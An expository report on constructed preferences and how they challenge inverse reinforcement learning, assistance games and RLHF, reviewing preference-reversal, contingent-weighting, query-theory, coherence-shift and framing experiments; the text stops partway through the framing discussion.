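# AI assistance when people construct their preferences as they choose

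## Constructed preferences and the assumptions of AI assistance

A constructed preference is a ranking of options that a person forms while choosing or being asked, with no settled ranking beforehand. Research that began around 1970 led many psychologists to conclude that people form a good share of their preferences this way. This matters for AI because many systems infer what a person wants from choices, ratings or instructions, and then act on the inference. If the person had no ranking until the system asked for one, it is not obvious what the system has learned.

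*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a first-time buyer of hiking boots who asks an AI shopping assistant for a recommendation. She can give her size, her budget and a colour. She does not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs (the studs of the tread) affects what terrain she can safely walk on. She does not yet know how wide a fit or how deep a tread she wants, but if asked, she might say "medium" because it sounds safe, or pick the deep tread because it came first in the list. A program that records her reply will store it in the same form as her shoe size.

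### Preference, utility and choice

A preference is a subjective comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes this from calling one thing good, which involves no comparison, and from holding that X is better than Y in some impersonal sense. Standard theories of choice also require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

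A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. It can represent a person's ranking only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters for a plain ranking, but when outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of the outcomes, and the sizes of the differences between the numbers also matter. The AI counterpart is the reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome.

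In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On the simplest version of this revealed preference approach, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. Most economists did not abandon mental states entirely, but they kept the technique of inferring a person's ranking of options from her choices.

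The technique also requires procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking must give the same ranking. Slovic compares this to weighing in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Two objects come out in the same order of weight whether one compares them on a pan balance or weighs each on a sliding scale. Elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting a person to express a preference, should work the same way, so that choosing between two boots and naming a price for each agree on which is better. A related condition is that the ranking should not change with the frame, meaning any feature of how options are presented, such as wording, order or default, that does not alter the options themselves. If either condition fails, Slovic points out, no utility function represents the person's responses.

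### Constructed, discovered or changed

Suppose the buyer ends her conversation with the assistant by saying she wants a deep tread. She could have come to say this in at least three ways.

She may have discovered a preference she already had before the assistant said anything. Perhaps she has always hated feeling unsure of her footing, and a minute on a wet ramp in shallow-soled boots made her aware of it.

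She may have constructed her preference during the conversation. In that case, nothing about her had determined beforehand how much grip mattered relative to weight and price, and she formed a ranking from whatever came up.

Or her preference may have changed, with one settled ranking replacing another. This could happen to an experienced walker who had chosen shallow treads for years, but not to a true first-time buyer, because she would have had no settled ranking of treads to replace.

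Philosophers draw a related distinction between kinds of incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a gap in a person's ranking uniquely resolvable if a complete ranking already exists and the person can find it by observation, introspection or inference. A gap is multiply resolvable if it is undetermined how the person will fill it. There are also gaps that nobody can fill, as when a person cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Discovery fits the uniquely resolvable gap and construction fits the multiply resolvable one, although the entry does not draw that parallel.

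An observer cannot tell from the buyer's final answer alone whether she changed, discovered or constructed her preference, but evidence from before the conversation helps. If she gave the same answer several times beforehand, in several equivalent wordings, she had a settled ranking, and a different but equally steady answer afterwards is good evidence that her preference changed. If her early answers were missing or inconsistent, change is ruled out, and the question is whether she went on to discover a preference or construct one.

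To tell whether a buyer discovered her preference or constructed it, a researcher would need to know what she would have said after a different conversation. Nobody can have a first conversation twice, so the researcher would have to randomly assign many first-time buyers to conversations that present the same information in a different order or format. If buyers discover preferences that follow from their existing dispositions, about the same share should want a deep tread after either conversation, while constructed preferences will vary with the conversation. The test is imperfect because a clumsy question can distort the report of a preference that does exist, though in that case more experience with the boots should bring the two groups back together. Constructed preferences can also become stable, so someone who tests the buyer a month later may find that she consistently likes deep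 treads and never learn that the order of a list produced this preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose similar checks for people who rate AI outputs, such as repeating the item later, rewording it and shuffling the order. They also consider a possibility that the boot case leaves out, the non-attitude, which is an answer with no preference behind it. A rater who gives wildly different scores to a routine greeting had nothing to weigh up, whereas one who wavers over an ambiguous reply may be weighing real considerations differently each time, and that inconsistency carries some information about what she cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these two kinds of inconsistency overlap heavily in practice.

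Not all authors use "construct" in this sense. Saracay and colleagues apply it to their boot buyer, but their model of users who form preferences in conversation gives each user a target item from the start. That item's features determine every preference the user will come to hold, so in this report's terms the user discovers preferences rather than constructing them.

### Three routes from behaviour to a goal

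Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The program starts from a record of what someone does in each situation, assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some reward function, and looks for reward functions that would make it so. Many usually fit, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule. Ng and Russell suggested favouring a reward function that sets the observed behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. A robot that watches a person every morning could infer that coffee has a high reward for her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues remark in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the robot should aim to maximise her reward rather than end up wanting coffee itself.

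People make mistakes, so later versions assume only that better options are more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(person chooses c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the better one. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for different reward functions. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the boot buyer: a deep tread is worth one point more to her than a shallow one, or one point less. With β set to 1, a single choice of the deep tread raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%, and five such choices raise it above 99%. The calculation treats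 the five choices as independent evidence, even if she chose the deep tread each time because it was at the top of the list.

Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula that covers demonstrations also covers comparisons, physical corrections and spoken instructions, provided the program has a list of what the person could have done instead. For example, switching a robot off counts as choosing "off" over letting it continue.

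An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At the start, reward parameters θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees their values. The two then act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on θ, while the robot updates its beliefs about θ from what the human does. Because both do better when the robot understands the goal, the human has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn.

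One of their examples shows how much the human has to know. A person and a robot make office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If only her own two items counted, the person should make two staples. A robot that started with all values of θ equally likely and took this choice at face value would then put θ at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot infers that she values the two roughly equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She can guide the robot this way because she knows that θ is 0.49, knowledge that someone who has never compared paperclips with staples would not have.

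Recent papers still use this set-up. In the building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the human sees the plan of the finished house from the start, and the assistant has to infer it from her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the objective as "known to the human but, a priori, unknown to the robot".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people's ratings or comparisons favour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and video games. The program showed a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long. The person picked the better one, called them equal, or said she could not compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgments by giving each clip a score.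 The scores determined the probability of preferring a clip by the same exponential rule as above. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the program to behave in ways that scored well, and the cycle repeated with new clips. For chatbots, the clips become pairs of written replies.

Two details of that procedure matter for constructed preferences. Christiano and colleagues excluded every pair that the person could not compare, so the reward model was never trained on cases where someone reported having no ranking. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and so modeled inconsistency as error around a true score.

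### The assumption they share

All three methods treat behaviour as the product of a reward function that exists before the interaction starts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the common form of this assumption, which is that the recorded preferences come from a process that depends on an unobservable "ground-truth" reward function. None of the standard formulas can represent a person who has not yet ranked the options. Describing that person as indifferent would be wrong, because being indifferent between two options means ranking them as equal.

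Assistance games make the strongest commitment to preexisting preferences, because they fix the person's reward parameters, θ, before anyone acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these parameters "static". Dynamic-reward models drop this restriction and let the person's reward function change under the AI's influence. RLHF assumes less than assistance games do, since Christiano and colleagues say only that one can view the fitted reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and a reward model can predict raters' choices tolerably well whatever produced them.

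A strict believer in revealed preference could go further and drop the causal claim everywhere, treating a utility function as a summary of choices that need not be their cause. This is a fair defence of a program that only describes choices. But an assistant uses the reward function to act in situations where the person has not chosen, and the summary is reliable there only if whatever produced her old choices would also produce the new ones. If the order of a list produced her old choices, this condition fails when the order changes.

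Plenty of cases do meet the assumption. The boot buyer had a budget and a shoe size before she opened the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many RLHF tasks, especially those where one reply is clearly better, also come close enough to meeting it. They worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may be considering the question for the first time.

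### From gambling experiments to AI alignment

The idea that people construct preferences grew out of an anomaly called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971. A person ranks one of two options higher when asked one way, and the other higher when asked another way. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect had no bearing on economics, but they could not eliminate the reversals. Over the next decade psychologists began to ask what the effect implied about preferences in general, instead of treating it as a curiosity of gambling.

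In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated three views of people's values with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, which matches the view that values exist, like body temperature, and can be measured with some error. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their own values as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic opened his 1995 article with the story and sided with the third umpire. He wrote that people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", for example by starting from one salient number and adjusting it, or by relying on the most important attribute. He limited the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes or surgical treatments. He also discussed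 a practical conclusion he had reached with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein two years earlier, that those who ask people to value something like a wetland should see themselves as architects of a defensible answer rather than archaeologists uncovering one.

None of this makes people irrational. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, grants that it is a mistake to prefer a treatment described as curing 80% of patients to one described as failing to cure 20%, but denies that constructing preferences is in general a mistake of that kind. People often lack a complete and stable ranking of everything they might want, and she considers this reasonable.

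By 2018, critics were raising related doubts about preference-based methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) combined these doubts into a single critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and attribute four claims to it: that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agency means maximising expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI aligned with many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Few researchers explicitly hold all four, but most methods rely on at least two.

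Their objection to the first claim matters most here. A preference records that a person ranks X above Y, but not why. They argue that without the reasons, a program is unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. They propose to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately on each value she cares about, then commensurates by trading the values off against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The boot buyer could easily judge each pair for safety, comfort and cost and still have no rate of exchange between those values. Her ranking would then have gaps, which an ordinary utility function cannot represent.

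This is a milder kind of construction than Slovic's. If a person's values are stable and only her rankings change, an assistant could still learn those values and help her apply them to boots she has never seen. It is an open question whether her trade-offs between those values are stable too. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought they were not. In 1981 he wrote, "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights", and argued that deciding is partly a matter of assigning them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for this by letting the trade-offs depend on context. They conclude that an AI assistant should be aligned with norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than with a user's preferences as such.

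By 2026 alignment research was drawing directly on the psychological literature. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite Slovic and list "preferences are dynamic" and "preferences are constructed" as separate axioms. They want alignment research to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of aiming at a fixed target. But the distinction between the two axioms is hard to maintain. Kanwal and Tran classify the tendency to like an option more after choosing it as "dynamic", then note that this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. A person who had hardly any ranking before she chose has constructed a preference rather than replaced one.

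## How the method of asking changes the answer

The best-known preference reversal involves two bets. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average winnings are almost the same, at $3.95 a play for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Three years earlier, they had found that people choose between bets mainly by the chances of winning and losing, but price them mainly by the amounts of money involved.

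They tested 173 male undergraduates on 12 such pairs. The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They never played the bets. In six pairs that had no bets in common, the students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they later put the higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases, and 127 of the 173 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The other six pairs gave almost identical results.

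Indifference does not explain these contradictions. The students had rated how strongly they felt about each choice on a four-point scale. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was about the same for choices they later contradicted (3.10) as for choices they later confirmed (3.06).

Carelessness also doesn't explain why students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Students making random mistakes should sometimes do the opposite too, but they put a higher price on the safe bet in only 6% of the cases where they chose the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a model in which each student has one true preference but sometimes misreports it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the model can match the results only if p × (1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because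 that product never exceeds 0.25.

In a second experiment, the bets varied more widely, over 49 pairs, and students gave the most they would pay to play each bet. They chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. Possible losses had no such effect on the prices they gave. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more likely students were to put the higher price on the long shot, but the difference in prizes had no effect on which bet they chose.

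Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer display and a roulette wheel, and visitors bought their own chips. Forty-four people completed 53 games, including a sheep rancher, a mathematician and seven casino dealers. Most played for five cents a chip, though one lost $82.75.

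| Who played, and how they set prices | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino visitors, real bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

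Buying prices produce fewer reversals because people ask for more when they sell than they offer when they buy, and most reversals come from high asking prices for long shots. But reversals don't seem to arise only because people overprice whatever they own, or ask a high price so they can keep the bet and play it. Players in the casino game also reversed on unfavourable bets, which they could pay to avoid, and a general tendency to inflate prices should not have produced those reversals. In 85 of the 112 cases where a player chose the bet with the large possible loss, he then priced it as the worse of the two. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the rest because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly where a player had treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth avoiding.

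The 14 students who played for real had long individual instructions, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final one. Eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had three times chosen a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. An experimenter could use these answers as a money pump. She sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and she can repeat the cycle.

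Six of the eleven participants changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt, so at least for them the reversal was not a slip.

### Attempts to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts that would have let economists ignore preference reversals. The obvious suspicion was that real stakes would make people think harder and answer consistently. Economists apply their theory to decisions that matter to the person making them, and a student who will never play a bet has little reason to work out what it is worth.

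Slovic describes their other precautions. They let participants say they were indifferent, since a forced choice between two equally valued options wouldn't show a preference. They controlled for the order of the tasks and for income, because someone who has just won money may feel differently about risk. They tested whether people were bargaining, as sellers do when they open with a high price. They also ran the sessions themselves, in case participants behaved oddly in front of psychologists.

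The reversals persisted with real money, which even appeared to make them more common. This increase is less certain, because the usual measure counts reversals only among people who chose the safe bet, and stakes can also change how many people choose it.

Other economists tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs. Reilly put the cash on the desk in front of the participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the money pump on people who gave inconsistent answers. None of this eliminated reversals, but Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, did so in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have uncovered a preference that the early answers obscured, or the market may have taught people a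 consistent way to answer. The wider dispute over whether preferences are stable depends partly on which explanation is right.

### Overpricing the long shot

A preference reversal shows only that two answers conflict. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to identify the source of the conflict by adding a sum of cash as a third option alongside the two bets.

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $7. The researchers then offer her a choice between $5 and each bet. If she takes $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot. If she takes the safe bet over $5, she has underpriced the safe bet. If she instead takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, her preferences are not transitive, and no ranking fits her choices, even if her prices are ignored.

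Only about 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot. Loomes and Sugden, and separately Fishburn, had proposed theories that account for reversals by giving up transitivity, but such theories address a small part of the effect.

Slovic warns against concluding that choices reveal what people want and prices distort it. "Overpricing" here means only that a price is higher than the person's choices would justify, so the method uses choices as the standard without showing that they should be.

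### Contingent weighting

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original explanation was that a person who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for everything else. The prize is a natural starting point because it is in dollars, like the price. A chance of 1 in 3 is harder to turn into dollars, and she adjusts too little for it. This hardly affects her price for the safe bet, because $4 at 99% needs almost no adjustment, but it makes her price for the long shot much too high. When she chooses between the two bets, she can compare their chances and prizes directly, and has no such starting point.

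In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this into a general theory. For an option with two attributes, A and B, the basic formula is:

value when asked in way r = αᵣ × A + βᵣ × B

In ordinary utility theory a person has one α and one β. In contingent weighting the weights depend on r, the way of asking. For a bet, A can be the logarithm of the prize and B the logarithm of the chance of winning. If w is the ratio of the two weights, α ÷ β, then ranking bets by this formula is the same as ranking them by:

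chance of winning × (prize to the power of w)

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the small losses. Suppose w is 0.7 when a person chooses. The safe bet then scores 0.99 × 4^0.7, or 2.61, and the long shot scores 0.33 × 16^0.7, or 2.30, so she chooses the safe bet. Suppose the dollar scale raises w to 1 when she sets a price. The safe bet now scores 3.96 and the long shot 5.28, so she prices the long shot higher. The ranking flips when w crosses about 0.79, so no single w fits both her choice and her prices.

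Scale compatibility is one of two principles used to predict how the method of asking changes the weight people give each attribute. Under this principle, an attribute gains weight when it resembles the scale on which people answer. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by asking 77 Stanford students to predict the 1987 market values of 12 large companies from each company's 1986 market value in dollars and its 1987 profit rank. Half the students answered in dollars and half gave a rank from 1 to 100. The 1986 market value had a relative weight of 0.64 for students who answered in dollars and 0.32 for those who gave a rank.

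Part of this effect probably comes from anchoring on the matching number. To find out how much, Slovic and colleagues had students predict, in a similar task, other students' history results from their grade in one course and their class rank in another. People who predicted a grade favoured the student with the better grade 58% of the time, against 42% for people who predicted a rank. When participants instead picked which of two students would get the higher grade, or the higher rank, without naming a number, the figures were 56% and 49%. Removing the numerical anchor therefore more than halved the gap, but some compatibility effect remained.

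Unlike query theory or coherence shifts, scale compatibility predicts that preference reversals will be rarer when the prizes are not money. When Slovic and colleagues replaced the cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The theory also implies that reversals can occur without risk. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

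The other principle, prominence, is that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they match them. In a road safety problem, 67% of respondents chose a programme that would save more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups matched the same programmes by filling in a missing figure to make the two equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that choosing encourages people to look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money. Someone buying hiking boots might likewise choose the pair with the safer tread and then, if the shop asked how much extra that tread was worth, name a sum too small to justify her choice.

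Contingent weighting does not by itself show that people lack preferences. The students who predicted market values were estimating something with a correct answer, yet the response scale doubled or halved the weight they gave the evidence. It could also distort reports of an existing preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic interpreted their casino results this way in 1972, writing that people's strategies "do an injustice" to an underlying system of values.

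Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) propose that even more of a person's underlying values stay the same across tasks. In their theory, she attaches the same utilities to the prizes and the same subjective probabilities to winning them, but combines them differently, adding them when she rates how attractive a bet is and multiplying them when she prices it. If they are right, an observer who knew the rule for each task could infer her stable utilities from her answers.

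The prominence effect is harder to treat as a misreport. To call the road-safety answers biased, we would need to know how much money respondents really thought saving a life was worth, and the two ways of asking imply very different amounts. One of those amounts may be correct, but the experiment doesn't show which, and it seems at least as likely that most respondents had never settled on an amount.

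### Query theory

Prices and choices can also differ because they bring different things to mind. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, propose that a person judging an option asks herself a series of questions and answers them from memory, usually without noticing. The task determines which question comes first. Someone who has to pick one of three CDs starts with what she likes about each, while someone who has to reject one starts with what she dislikes. A person selling her house thinks of its good points before its drawbacks, and a buyer may do the reverse.

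The order matters because of interference, a well-established property of memory in which recalling some items temporarily makes competing items harder to recall. People who have just moved sometimes find it harder to remember their new telephone number after hearing the old one. Similarly, a seller who has just thought of four good things about her house will find it harder to think of its faults. She ends up with more reasons in favour than if she had started with the faults, so she sets a higher price.

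Stephen Hoch tested the effect of order in the mid-1980s. He asked everyone for reasons they would buy a consumer product and reasons they would not, but reversed the order for half of them. People gave more reasons for whichever question came first, and those who started with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy the product.

Later, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan applied the idea to the endowment effect, the tendency of people to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Sellers were more likely than buyers to begin by listing reasons that raised the object's value. When the researchers had sellers start with the reasons that lowered its value and buyers with the reasons that raised it, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had similarly found that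 people are less overconfident about a factual answer if they first think of reasons why it might be wrong.

These experiments changed the order of the reasons but kept the options and the response scale the same. Contingent weighting has no term for order, so it does not predict a difference. Query theory does not obviously explain why reversals become rarer when the prize is a dinner. Researchers could compare the two theories more sharply by having people list the long shot's drawbacks first and then price it in dollars. Interference would explain the overpricing if the price fell to the level implied by people's choices, but the dollar scale would be the better explanation if the price stayed high.

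According to query theory, people store experiences, facts and past reactions in memory, and form a ranking only when a task calls for one. For example, a buyer still has the memory of slipping on wet rock even if the question doesn't bring it to mind. Weber and Johnson therefore describe preferences as neither built afresh on every occasion nor completely stable.

Interference might hide a settled preference that would reappear once the interference wore off. Hoch partly tested this by running another version with a delay between the reasons and the prediction, since interference is short-lived. The first question lost its advantage, as expected, but the two groups did not converge. Instead, the second question now had more influence. This could be just a different memory bias hiding a settled preference, and the experiment does not rule that out. Still, changing the timing replaced one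 order effect with another and revealed no neutral answer.

Questions can affect people for much longer than interference does. Vicki Morwitz and her collaborators found that people asked once whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more of them over the following months than people who were not asked. Weber and Johnson think the question changes what is in memory, and note that people typically do not remember answering it.

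### Coherence shifts

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), found that the appeal of an option's features changes as a decision takes shape. The discussion so far has treated that appeal as fixed, with only the features' weight or how easily people remember them varying. The researchers asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to imagine they were about to graduate and to rate job features, such as a cubicle or a short commute. After a break, the students received two imaginary offers. Splendor, a department store chain, offered a short commute and a private office, but a lower salary and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered better pay and more holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle.

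The researchers swayed the decision by adding one fact about where the jobs were. They told half the students that Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and told the other half the opposite. Most students chose the job in the better location. When they rated the original features again, they liked the features of the chosen job more than before and those of the rejected job less. For example, students who chose the job with a cubicle now minded cubicles less, even though an office's neighborhood has no bearing on how pleasant it is to work in a cubicle.

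Simon and colleagues explain this as constraint satisfaction, a process in which many judgments adjust to one another until they fit together. A slight leaning towards one job makes its advantages look better, which in turn strengthens the leaning. As this repeats, the gap between the options widens until one seems clearly better and the person can choose with confidence.

According to an older explanation, cognitive dissonance, people re-evaluate their options only after committing to one, to justify the choice. To test whether the change comes before commitment, Simon and colleagues told another 80 students to wait before deciding because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs, and collected ratings during the wait. The ratings of students who eventually chose Bonnie's Best had already shifted towards it. The ratings of those who eventually chose Splendor had not shifted measurably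 by then, so only one of the two groups provides evidence that the change comes before commitment.

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested how long the shifts last. They had 28 students rate the features before seeing the offers, just after choosing, and again a week later, when the instructions said that both companies had moved out of state. By then, ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to about where they started. With 82 other students and two pairs of jobs, the researchers repeated the ratings after 10 to 15 minutes. Three of the four groups of choosers were already back near their starting point, but the group that had chosen Bonnie's Best was not. The researchers have no firm explanation for this, but they suggest that accepting a cubicle and a long commute for the money may have made those students think differently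 about the choice.

Changes in importance, which the students rated separately on a scale from 0 to 8, faded less completely. In the one-week experiment, the average importance of the chosen job's drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.57 when the students made their decision. A week later it was 4.75, which is not a significant recovery. The sample was small, so this may be noise, but it could also reflect a longer-lasting change in what people think matters.

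In the job experiments, people rated the same features on the same scale, yet their ratings moved in opposite directions depending on which job they were about to choose. The ratings also moved together, so an extra fact about one attribute shifted the ratings of unrelated ones. Neither contingent weighting nor query theory would predict this pattern.

Simon and colleagues stop short of the strongest version of the constructive view, even though the students' ratings were malleable. The students' choices mostly agreed with their ratings from before the offers, and the shifts widened an existing gap without reversing it. On this evidence, many of the students already had a weak preference, and deciding made it stronger. People construct the strength of the preference and their confidence in it.

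The inflation can still do harm. Simon and colleagues suggest that it helps to explain why people overpay, buy extended warranties and later wonder why they wanted what they bought. They also doubt that it always fades. Their students made an imaginary choice and then learned that both jobs were gone, but someone with a new car may go over the decision again every time they buy petrol. First-time choosers, such as new parents looking at pushchairs, may also learn something lasting from the decision. The timing of an assistant's question therefore matters as well as its form. If the assistant asks what someone wants in a job just after they have settled on an offer, it will probably record stronger preferences than it would have before the offer arrived.

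## Effects of framing, anchors and available options

Preference reversals depend on asking for preferences in two different ways, but answers can also shift when the method of asking stays the same. Experimenters have changed people's answers by rewording the options, showing them an irrelevant number, changing the other options available, and misleading them about what they chose. Some of these effects have held up much better than others in large-scale replications.

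### Lives saved and lives lost

The most famous wording experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 people read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

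If saving 200 out of 600 means that the other 400 die, A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that they avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. On this account, people who read "saved" tend to compare the outcomes with 600 deaths, while people who read "die" tend to compare them with none.

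Neither choice is a mistake in itself. As Gaines (2025) writes in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." But someone with a settled taste for or against gambling with lives should make the same choice in both versions.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. They found the effect again, at about half its original size. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them, was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in 1981. This is equivalent to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two versions, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and it varied between samples no more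 than expected by chance.

Gaines tried the problem on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, when people had been arguing about how to control COVID-19 for months. He asked them to imagine setting pandemic policy for their state, with 600 deaths a week at stake. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 points and not statistically significant. Two other findings suggest that people still respond to wording when the decision feels real. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, although the group was too small for a firm result. And when Gaines compared his result with 11 others from the same year, most of those were at least as large as the estimate by Klein and colleagues.

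Gaines's wording may explain part of the difference. In his "saved" version, the first option would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that 400 would die. He doubts that this explains the whole difference, because the answers to his "deaths" version differed most from the original.

A more basic objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it is sensible to choose differently. When he asked people how they had understood the numbers in a similar problem, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". So he added "exactly" to the disease problem. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain option in the "saved" version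 and 26% in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

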